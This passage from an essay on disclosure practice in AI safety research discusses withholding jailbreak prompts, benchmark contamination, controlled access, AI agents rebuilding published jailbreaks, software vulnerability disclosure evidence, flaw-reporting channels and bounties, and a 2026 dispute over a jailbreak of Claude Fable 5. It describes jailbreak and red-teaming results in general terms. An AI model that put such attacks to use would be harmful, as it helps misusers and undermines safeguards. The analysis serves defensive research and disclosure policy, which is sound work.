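Evidence about safety tests is weaker. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot. The most accurate model classified 91.0% of published test prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the prompts written for the study. Contamination would explain such a fall, but so would harder prompts, and the new prompts were of different kinds from the published ones. The study used only 145 new prompts,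 but the margin of error, 8.2 points either way, is far too small to account for a fall of 57 points. A better test of contamination would use new prompts that closely match the old ones in kind and difficulty.

Keeping a test private makes it useful for longer, but other people learn less from it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it, and calculates the risk of each by multiplying its severity by its likelihood, both scored between 0 and 1. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like may learn to pass it. The paper gives this a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, restricts testing on demand, which lowers the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. WinoGrande, a public test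 of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction, so its risk stays at 0.8.

These numbers are expert judgements, and McGregor and several of his co-authors also worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, so it isn't surprising that the two projects favour similar precautions. McGregor and colleagues accept that a test anyone can download may advance research faster than a private one, and they recommend secrecy mainly for benchmarks that people use to make real decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy.

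MLCommons also withheld the inner workings of its judge because of contamination, although they would be of little use to someone who wants to commit a crime. A developer that knew which models do the judging, and what instructions they follow, could train its own model to satisfy them without making its replies safer. MLCommons tested only open-weight models partly for a similar reason. It could run them where it controlled what happened to the data, whereas a company that runs its own model might keep a copy of every prompt it receives.

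MLCommons took the benchmark's 264 seeds from AILuminate's public practice set of about 12,000 prompts. If developers have trained on that set, their models may refuse the plain seeds unusually often but refuse the jailbroken versions no more than before, which would inflate the Resilience Gap. MLCommons plans to draw future seeds from a private set.

Researchers should say whether they are withholding each item to prevent misuse or to avoid contaminating a test, because contamination stops mattering once the test is retired. They can then publish prompts that would be of little use to a misuser, but a prompt that would help someone build a weapon is still dangerous.

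### When the description gives the method away

MLCommons could describe its attacks in broad categories while withholding the details. This is often harder in smaller studies. In *ADVERSA*, Harry Owiredu-Ashley withheld his successful prompts except on request. He also left out two of the study's five harmful objectives, and offers summaries of them to "verified" safety researchers. He notified no developer, which is harder to defend if companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026).

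His other releases, which include the conversation logs and the language model he trained to write the attacks, seem less cautious. Each log originally recorded the attacker's prompts, so the public copies are consistent with his policy only if he removed them. Anyone who has the attacking model doesn't need his prompts, because the model can write new ones for other purposes. The model needs expensive hardware and sometimes refuses to attack, which limits its usefulness, but it probably still helps a capable misuser more than the handful of prompts he withheld would.

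Another team released much less, which may have made little difference. In November 2025 researchers at Icaro Lab in Italy reported a new kind of jailbreak but published none of their prompts, for security reasons according to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025). Both that headline and the study's title give the general idea. One of the researchers also told DW that nobody on the team had any special skill at writing such prompts, so readers could conclude that they needed none either. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content*, a database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists a success rate of 62% across 25 models.

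The usual advice is to describe the phenomenon and withhold the method, but here a single phrase in the title conveys both. A vaguer title would have made the finding hard for other researchers to understand, let alone check. Withholding the prompts kept the most effective examples out of training data and away from people who would simply copy them, but it also prevented outsiders from checking the success rate on the same prompts.

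For a finding like this, choosing which prompts to print does little to prevent misuse. The researchers have to decide earlier whether to announce the finding at all, and whether to wait until developers have had time to respond. Researchers have also begun to test how easily people can rebuild less obvious methods from a published description.

### Who gets the withheld material

Researchers can share withheld material under controlled access, only with identified people who accept conditions on its use. Applicants typically explain who they are and why they want the material, and agree not to pass it on. The holder checks each application. The same arrangement is common for text about suicide and self-harm, where it also protects the people who wrote the text.

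The holder of withheld material may be a single author, as with *ADVERSA*, or an organisation such as MLCommons, which keeps its prompts, replies, human labels and scores for "authorized auditors and researchers". Others manage access requests through a website. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes a collection of 1,554 prompts and a plan to publish the code but restrict access to the prompts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Researchers who work on defences can request access. The makers of the four earlier collections that the prompts came from get 14 days' notice before anyone receives access.

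All four collections were already public, so this gate can't keep the prompts from a determined misuser. It can only restrict access to the researchers' sorting, which saves a misuser some effort by separating requests for working malicious programs from requests for general security knowledge. That saving is probably too small to justify making every honest user apply.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, publishes its procedure, its scoring rules, and prompts with the dangerous parts removed. It withholds from the public the full transcripts and the name of the provider whose model produced each one. The affected providers can see this material, as can peer reviewers who agree to keep it confidential.

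Researchers might quietly change restricted evidence after a challenge. The study guards against this with a cryptographic commitment. In the simplest version, the researchers run the whole archive through a function that turns it into a short string of characters, and give reviewers that string at the start. Changing even one letter of the archive would produce a different string. An auditor who later receives the archive can run the same function on it. If the strings match, nobody has altered the archive since reviewers received the string, though it may have contained mistakes from the beginning.

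Restrictions also carry over to later work that uses the material. Stanford AIMS Lab maintains a database of how models answered individual test items. The database can't show the questions from h4rm3l, a set of jailbreak tests whose makers restrict access. It can show only an identifier for each question and how the models responded, so readers can see where one model failed and another passed.

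Controlled access can also be unfair. Researchers promise material to "verified", "vetted", "trusted" or "bona fide" applicants, who can't tell from these words what they have to prove. A busy author will probably look for a university address or a list of publications. That favours people at well-known institutions over students, independent researchers and anyone whose university the author has never heard of. Owiredu-Ashley describes himself as an independent researcher, so a strict rule about affiliation could exclude him from material like his own.

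Restricting access to insiders also makes the results less convincing. One unnamed MLCommons member organisation had reviewed the attacks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* by the time it came out. The benchmark's contributors include people from Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models it tests are Google's. None of this suggests that anyone distorted the results, but outsiders have to trust that no one did.

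Researchers could reduce the unfairness by judging the project and its security arrangements instead of the applicant's employer. They could also publish their criteria, answer within a fixed time, report how many applicants they reject, and let someone outside the project hear appeals.

For some purposes the applicant doesn't need to see the material. MLCommons already offers developers a practice version of AILuminate that uses the same private judge as the official test, so they get a score without seeing how the judge works. An outside critic could submit replies that people had already labelled to a similar service and find out how often the judge's ratings differ from the labels. MLCommons would have to limit the number of submissions, because a developer with unlimited attempts could learn to score well with the judge without making its model safer.

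## Whether withholding the method prevents misuse

Withholding a method could stop people from misusing it, delay them, or only make misuse require more effort, skill or money. Arguments about secrecy often fail to distinguish these effects. If someone rebuilds a withheld jailbreak in a week, withholding did not stop everyone, but critics may wrongly conclude that it is useless even though it could still delay misuse or make it harder.

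Withholding a method might prevent misuse, delay it, or make it take more effort, and each claim needs different evidence. Showing that withholding prevents misuse would require tracking withheld methods for years, and some misuse might still go unnoticed. To measure delay, researchers could compare how soon misuse began after similar weaknesses were published, some with the method and some without. To measure effort, they could compare how much time and expertise people need to get an attack working with and without the published method. The results will also depend on how skilled the misusers are.

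A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. Suppose a developer needs 30 days to repair a model, and withholding the method keeps misusers from working it out for 20 days. They then have 10 days to exploit the flaw instead of 30. If the same flaw is in an open-weight model that people will run for another three years, the 20 days are less than 2% of the time available to misusers. Withholding the method can still help even if the model is never repaired, because misuse takes more effort and some people will give up.

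### Rebuilding attacks from published papers

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to rebuild 30 published jailbreak techniques. Each took an average of 28.2 minutes to rebuild, and success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than those originally reported.

The rebuilding was less exact than 0.26 points suggests, because results above and below the original rates cancelled out. The average difference was 5.7 points when direction is ignored. The 28.2 minutes also exclude the work of designing the system, which a misuser would have to repeat or get from someone else.

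The agents could read both the paper and the original researchers' code for 22 of the techniques. They rebuilt the other eight from the paper's text alone. Going by the published results, those eight scored about 4.5 points below the reported rates on average, while the 22 with code scored about 2 points above. The two groups contained different techniques, so access to code may not explain the whole difference.

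Fang and colleagues also made a more direct comparison by having the agents rebuild five techniques both with and without the code. The mean success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, while the original papers had reported 77.0%. The five included the techniques whose rebuilt versions had most outperformed the originals, so the code may have made more difference here than it usually does. A success rate of 66.5% would probably still be enough for someone who wanted to misuse the techniques.

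All of this evidence is about withholding code, because the papers described their methods. It suggests that withholding only the program gives little protection when a paper explains the method in full. It doesn't show whether withholding the method as well would prevent misuse, because the experiment didn't test the agents on papers that gave only the behaviour, its rate and the broad conditions.

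A better test would use weaknesses that a developer has already repaired. Researchers would write several accounts of each weakness, from a bare statement that it exists to a complete description, and randomly assign the accounts to teams with the same agents and budget. The share of teams that never managed to exploit the weakness would help show whether withholding stops misuse, and the time and money the other teams spent would help show whether it delays misuse or makes it more expensive. The weaknesses would have to be unpublished, since an agent might otherwise have learned the method during training.

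### What happened in software security

Security researchers have argued about disclosure for much longer, and some of them have measured its effects on software companies and attackers.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) asked whether vendors release patches sooner once a vulnerability is public. They combined records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure makes a vendor that has not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If the chance of a patch were the same every day, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40.

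These vulnerabilities were not disclosed or kept secret at random, so differences in severity could distort the estimate. People may be more inclined to report serious flaws privately, and vendors may fix them quickly whether or not anyone else knows of them. A statistical model can adjust for severity only as well as the records measure it. The estimate also covers the publication of vulnerability information in general, so it doesn't show whether announcing a flaw without the method would put as much pressure on a vendor as a detailed announcement.

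In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before its public disclosure. They took vulnerabilities that had since been disclosed and identified malicious files that exploited them. They then searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products to find out when those files had first appeared.

"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, identified 18 software vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and one lasted 30 months, so secrecy had not stopped the attackers who already knew about the vulnerabilities. But most of these attacks reached few computers, and the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 after disclosure.

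The study is good evidence that many more attackers exploit a flaw once it is public, but weaker evidence of how much of that increase disclosure caused. It has no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, and some attacks might have spread anyway. Disclosure also tends to coincide with a patch, which attackers can study to find the flaw it repairs. The average of 312 days does not describe secret flaws in general, because the method could find only those that attackers had already exploited.

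Attackers moved quickly in many cases. Of the vulnerabilities that malicious files on people's computers exploited, 42% had an exploit in circulation within 30 days of disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras also cite an earlier study of public exploit archives, in which 94% of exploits dated from within 30 days of disclosure or earlier. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second is a share of exploits rather than vulnerabilities and includes demonstrations that nobody used in an attack. Fang and colleagues' agents also produced working attacks quickly, but this is not evidence that misusers will do the same or carry out such attacks.

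Attackers can stay ahead of defenders even when a patch exists. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research covering 15 months. For about nine of those months, attackers exploited vulnerabilities faster than defenders patched them, and for the other six they were slower. The researchers concluded that when exploit code is released can give either side the advantage. A short delay in releasing it may therefore achieve little if defenders are slow to patch.

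### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Withholding a method prevents the least misuse when misusers would soon discover it themselves. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports on research by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, into a private collection of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities. RAND estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year.

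Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reported a higher figure in *Taking Stock*. In their data, 12.7% of vulnerabilities had more than one independent discoverer, and the rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For those two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

The studies may differ because the private collection contained flaws that are unusually hard to find, whereas many people look for bugs in Chrome and Android. Both figures may also be too low, because the records omit anyone who rediscovers a flaw and tells nobody. Still, neither study supports the assumption that someone else is bound to find a flaw soon. If the same were true of language models, researchers should usually assume a fairly low q, the probability in the marginal comparison that misusers would get the detail without the publication.

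The cluster of rediscoveries in the first month suggests that people often look in the same place at about the same time, perhaps because a new version or testing tool has just come out. A researcher who finds a weakness in a newly released model should therefore take rediscovery more seriously than the yearly averages suggest.

### What carries over to language models

People may exploit a weakness in a language model long before a researcher writes about it, as they do with software. In either case, publicity can lead more people to exploit the weakness. Old copies of an open-weight model keep the weakness even after a newer version fixes it, like computers whose owners never install a patch.

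Findings about how quickly software exploits are misused may apply less well to language models. A working prompt might spread faster than a software exploit because using it takes no programming, but the misuse might also end sooner if the developer hosts the model and can fix it for all users at once.

Arora and colleagues' measure of success, the release of a software patch, is hard to apply to language models. A patch is a reasonable sign that the vendor has dealt with the problem, but retraining a model might only reduce a harmful behaviour from 40% of replies to 5%. If publicity persuades a developer to announce a fix sooner, users benefit only to the extent that the rate of harmful replies falls and stays down.

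Rediscovery may well be more common in language models than in software, because anyone who can type a prompt can look for a weakness, and models from several developers often share the same one. Rediscovery may also get easier as agents improve, since an agent can try thousands of wordings. These are reasons to expect a higher q, but it still needs to be measured.

None of the studies above measures how soon misusers start using a published weakness in a language model, or how often people independently find the same one. *Jailbreak Foundry* is recent, but its agents were working for researchers. Outsiders would struggle to repeat Bilge and Dumitras's study with chatbots, because the relevant conversations are mostly in developers' private logs. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no log.

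Developers could supply some of the missing data without revealing any prompts. They could publish how often two people independently report the same behaviour, and how long after a method is published it first appears in their logs. The second figure would be less certain because they might have to identify reworded versions of the method. Even a rough figure would be better than assuming that software and language models behave alike.

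### The case for openness

Opponents of withholding often object that secrecy leaves users uninformed. This is a good reason to publish the phenomenon, but users can usually protect themselves without knowing the method, as with the bookkeeping assistant. Evidence from Arora and colleagues indicates that publicity may also prompt a developer to act faster, but it doesn't show that the method must be published to have this effect.

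A harder objection to answer is that others cannot check a result without the material behind it. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg provide a good example in *The Pain Axis*, first published in September 2026. They looked for a pattern of internal activity in language models that goes with text about pain, then artificially strengthened it, which researchers call steering. They told the steered models that pressing a button would relieve their pain. In some trials, pressing it switched the steering off, and in others it did nothing.

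If the models were pressing the button for relief, they should have stopped once they got it. When the button's description also included some harm, the two larger models pressed it again in 24–72% of trials after it had worked and in 88–97% after it had not, which on its own looks like relief-seeking.

But the same difference appears when the researchers steer a model with a random pattern with no particular connection to pain. In one of the models, the gap between the fake and the working button was 58 percentage points with the pain pattern and 52 with random ones. Whether a model presses again therefore depends mainly on whether the steering is still on. The original experiment by Tagliabue and colleagues had no fake-button trials with a random pattern, so even careful reporting of its percentages could not have revealed this.

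Tagliabue and colleagues had released their code and logs, which outsiders used to reanalyse the result and rerun the experiment. Allchin and colleagues published a replication in September, the same month as the original, and concluded that the models were not seeking relief. In their October 31 version, Tagliabue and colleagues adopt the narrower reading and cite several of the independent analyses.

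The replications have not been peer reviewed. Tagliabue and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their own follow-up experiments, so openness may not have been necessary for the correction. But it let people with no stake in the original claim test it within weeks, and it gave readers evidence for the correction that didn't depend on trusting the original team.

Herr and colleagues had a similar experience after making the data for *Taking Stock* public. A critic examined the data and objected that they did not support the published rate of rediscovery. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes in July 2017, the month *Taking Stock* came out. The revised paper appeared in October with broadly similar results. Outsiders could not examine RAND's private collection in the same way, so they have less reason to trust RAND's lower estimate.

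### Whether controlled access preserves checking

Defenders of withholding can reply that researchers can let others check their work without publishing everything, by giving vetted people controlled access to the code and logs. Whether this would have worked for *The Pain Axis* depends on the conditions of access.

Outsiders would have needed permission to change the code and run the experiment themselves with a fake button and a random pattern, because the logs lacked this crucial comparison. They would also have needed permission to publish an unfavourable result without the original team's approval, and an answer to their request within days to finish in the same month.

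The rules about who may apply matter too. Tagliabue and colleagues thank people "from independent researchers to AI labs" for their feedback. Admitting only university staff would have excluded some of them. Others might never have applied, since people may download a file out of curiosity without suspecting an error, but few will fill in a form and wait a fortnight without a particular reason.

Giving more people access to the method increases both the chance that someone finds a mistake and the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 39% with fifty. A few careful checkers may be enough for a dangerous method, provided that someone other than its authors chooses them. But it is difficult to know in advance whom to choose, and the people who corrected *The Pain Axis* selected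 themselves.

Tagliabue and colleagues also had little reason to restrict their code. Steering requires access to a model's internal workings, and someone with that access probably has easier ways to misuse the model. There is more reason to restrict the files for a jailbreak that works on many live products, because anyone who can use them to check the success rate can also use them to carry out the attack. If researchers withhold the files, they may have to accept slower and less varied criticism. They should also claim less for the result until someone independent has been able to run the experiment.

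## Telling developers before the public

Researchers who withhold a method from the public can still give it to the developer, who is often the only one who can fix the model. Under coordinated disclosure, they have to record the evidence, reach the right person and agree with the company on how serious the flaw is before they publish. Any of these steps can go wrong when the finding is about a model's behaviour.

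Suppose a small company sells the bookkeeping assistant from the earlier examples but rents the underlying model from a large developer. A researcher finds that the assistant will approve a false total if the user insists, and that models from three other developers do the same.

### Recording the evidence

A screenshot of one wrong answer is weak evidence, so the researcher has to show how often the mistake happens. If the assistant approves 60 of 200 false totals, the measured rate is 30% (95% confidence interval about 24% to 37%). The 200 totals must also resemble the ones real customers enter. If the researcher kept only totals that the assistant had already wrongly approved, the measured rate would be too high, and the company could fairly reject the report.

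*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws. Two of its authors, Longpre and Appel, summarise the form in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The finder names the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. The form also includes tags that help the company decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in the model's output, the finder should also state how often the bad output appears.

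The entry for policies is hard to fill in for the bookkeeping case, since the developer may have no policy against agreeing with a customer's arithmetic. Cattell and colleagues propose that the finder cite the model card instead, where the developer explains what a model is for and where it is known to fail. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside that stated intent and scope. One of their sample commitments is that a malware detector will have a false-positive rate of 0.001, which anyone with enough data can check. The developer of a chatbot is more likely to promise something like "helpful and accurate", and could dispute whether a 30% failure rate breaks that promise.

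Most existing forms collect only the model's name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues, who were designing the FLARE-AI form, that they also need the model's version, the user's location (because laws differ) and the product through which the finder reached the model. The product is especially important in this example because the model may resist false totals on its developer's website but accept them in the assistant, whose maker has added its own instructions.

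Sometimes the finder should not keep the evidence. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even for someone who intends to report them, and the law may also cover images that a model has generated. FLARE-AI therefore has a question about such material at the start, and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

### Finding someone who will take the report

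Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting channels run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 channels allowed anonymous reports.

The channel a researcher finds may not cover model behaviour. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers technical faults in the company's websites and applications. It excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with the content of their replies, subject to Anthropic's discretion. People can report jailbreaks or other safety concerns by email instead. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) also links to a form for reporting universal jailbreaks, which work consistently across many harmful requests, but the form covers only those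 that elicit information about biological threats.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave gave the fullest account of the other companies' channels in August 2026. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, has found serious jailbreaks himself. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for governments and for developers including OpenAI. They know the channels from experience, but people like them would also gain from the year-round, paid reporting they recommend.

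According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes that paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google's exclusion may be only partial, since Longpre and colleagues found that its programme accepted three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also wrote that researchers outside the bounty programmes had nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak, but Anthropic's form for biological threats is at least a partial exception.

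| Channel | Model behaviour it accepts | Terms for the finder |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security policy | None, but it gives an email address for safety concerns | May publish security flaws once Anthropic agrees on the timing |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Claude Fable 5 | Cyber jailbreaks of that model, from anyone | May publish once Anthropic agrees on the timing |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons bounties | Weapons jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | May publish nothing without the company's consent |
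| Google's buttons inside its products | Any reply that a user wants to flag | Gets no acknowledgement and cannot follow the report |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw in any system | Chooses who receives the report |

The bookkeeping finding fits only the last two rows, and perhaps Anthropic's email address. An email address may not be enough, even for a far more dangerous finding. Barton-Cooper says he wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. He says he included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. This is one man's account of one report, and the company may have acted on it without telling him. But a finder who hears nothing more cannot tell whether to wait, write again or warn someone else.

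Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to this silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's record of its model's dangers might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Such fear is a plausible motive for ignoring reports in general, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that it explains this case.

Google says it relies on reports made inside its products because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes a disclosure programme the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They are probably right about many jailbreaks, because a developer can train a filter to recognise dangerous requests. Google has a better case with the bookkeeping finding, because a filter would have to detect that the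 total is wrong after the model has stopped flagging the error. Still, the finder should get an acknowledgement even if the repair is slow, and a thumbs-down button offers no way to report a rate measured over 200 conversations.

### Legal protection and secrecy

The researcher may have broken the developer's terms of service just by running the test. Longpre and Appel point out that such terms can prohibit "automatic data collection", which might well cover 200 scripted conversations. They want developers to publish rules of engagement, which tell testers what they may and may not do, and to offer a safe harbour. Their safe harbour would be a promise not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher broke the rules.

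Anthropic offers a safe harbour in its disclosure policy, but on narrower terms. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models, and Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher made a good-faith effort to follow it. Someone who emails in a jailbreak therefore can't be sure that the safe harbour applies. Anthropic also promises only that it won't take legal action. A developer could keep such a promise and still close the researcher's account, leaving the researcher unable to check the fix.

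Bounty programmes settle some of this uncertainty by contract, but they require secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic bars participants in its weapons bounty from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent. OpenAI puts all prompts, replies, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. These restrictions have no end date, whereas a software embargo normally lasts a few months. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

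Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the developer fixes it, criminals can use it in the meantime. Anthropic says it coordinates the timing of security disclosures to prevent such harm. Some material remains dangerous even after the fix. A jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may work on another's, and a transcript containing real weapons instructions is dangerous as long as the instructions are correct.

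These reasons justify withholding prompts and transcripts for a long time, perhaps permanently, but they don't justify stopping a researcher from revealing that a serious jailbreak existed and how long the company took to repair it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements under which researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers.

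Anthropic's cyber programme for Claude Fable 5 is already more open than that. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can report it to other companies, though Anthropic pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the programme differs from the weapons bounty because of outside pressure on Anthropic rather than the size of the risk, since the company opened it just after a public dispute with the US government. Another possible explanation is that many defenders can use the details of a cyber weakness, while very few people have a legitimate use for the details of a weapons jailbreak.

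### Failures that nobody provoked

Most of these channels were designed for reporting attacks, but a chatbot can also give a dangerous reply to a person in distress who was only looking for help. In that case the user is at risk, and there may be no trick to report.

A researcher can submit such a finding in several places. FLARE-AI explicitly accepts it. The person filing the report must say whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, but answering "no" only changes which questions follow. Longpre and colleagues also list an OpenAI form for safety incidents and several public databases, including the AI Incident Database, that accept reports of harm or potential harm without an attacker. Anthropic accepts reports of safety issues in general by email.

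Getting a developer to treat the finding as a defect is harder. The public databases can record it but can't fix it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but the policy containing that promise excludes content problems. Security bodies are a poor fit too. As Cattell and colleagues explain, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a callous reply to someone thinking of suicide damages none of these.

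A developer might also object that it never offered its chatbot as a counsellor. Cattell and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and proposed a "common use" clause in the model card. Once a use passed a set threshold, such as a percentage of users, the developer would have to accept reports about it, even if the developer had never intended that use. An independent panel would judge how severe and widespread the harm was. It could then recommend that the developer treat the behaviour as a flaw or take temporary precautions, or decide that the public should know.

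This would help with distressed users, who may confide in a general-purpose assistant because it is already on their phone. But Cattell and colleagues do not specify the threshold, and usually only the developer knows how many people use its model this way. The panel would need access to those figures, or the developer could keep a use out of scope by never counting it. A percentage is also a doubtful test for a rare but deadly failure, because if 0.1% of a service's 100 million users turn to it in a crisis, that is 100,000 people.

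### When the two sides disagree

In ordinary software disclosure, a finder whose report the company rejects has little choice but to go public. In the process Cattell and colleagues designed, the finder can instead appeal any rejection to an independent panel. The developer first checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour breaches the model's stated intent and scope. It can also reject a report on statistical grounds.

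Suppose the bookkeeping company replies that the researcher's 200 totals were unusual and that its assistant approves only 2% of the false totals its customers enter. The researcher can't check this, because the evidence is in customers' private accounts. The panel could ask for the company's data and decide with the company whether the researcher may see any of it. If the data didn't support the company's claim, the panel would recognise the flaw and the company would have to begin work on a fix.

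The weak point of this arrangement is that companies have to agree to it. Cattell and colleagues expect few disputes to reach the panel, and suggest that expert panels already planned for AI audits could take on the work. They planned a trial at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In a later post, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report testing ideas about coordinated flaw disclosure at the conference with hundreds of participants. A company that volunteers for such an event has much less at stake than one whose main product is in dispute.

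Even if both sides accept that a flaw exists, they may disagree about its severity. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with industry partners, that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
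- How many different tasks or targets does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for example if no fix will be available soon, but they cannot lower it.

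Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it just before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A grade can therefore go out of date. Researchers can use the same reasoning when deciding whether to publish, by considering what a jailbreak adds to existing tools.

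The last question makes the grade depend partly on disclosure. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero on that question, and one that is already public gets the full score. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity grade even if the model hasn't changed. Researchers who quote a grade should give its date and state whether the jailbreak was public at the time.

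The bookkeeping finding would score zero on the scale because the model gives an attacker no new ability, and so would a bad reply to someone in distress. Anthropic designed the scale for cyberattacks, so this isn't a fault in it, but a developer that ranked all its incoming reports by attacker capability would put such findings last. A more suitable scale for these findings would measure how often people at risk encounter the behaviour, how badly they could be hurt, and how likely they are to notice that the reply is wrong.

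### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A disagreement about severity led Anthropic to suspend a major product in June 2026. The company had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected security organisations. On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

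The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called this a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

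The government's side is harder to reconstruct. The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That is a reason to believe the jailbreak existed, but it doesn't establish how much harm it could do. CNAS also reports that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The analysis was written while talks continued, and it described the severity as still contested.

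Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30 when the government lifted the controls, adds to the earlier statement that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested eight other models, including several from competitors and some much weaker than Fable 5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It had nevertheless trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension.

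If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, and the order was disproportionate. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own behalf while its product was off the market. It also presented its severity scale only after the dispute, and the scale automatically assigns the lowest grade to any jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new, as Anthropic had argued on June 12. That argument is reasonable, and Anthropic drew up the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Even so, a shared scale would not have settled the dispute unless both sides trusted whoever scored the jailbreak.

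CNAS recommends that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on other companies' models before officials choose a response. They would consider how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it survives a long conversation or task, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain the technique. The response could range from a simple repair to cutting off public access. Under this process, someone other than Anthropic would have made the comparison with other models. But the government has its own interests, and a company in dispute with it might also want an independent panel.

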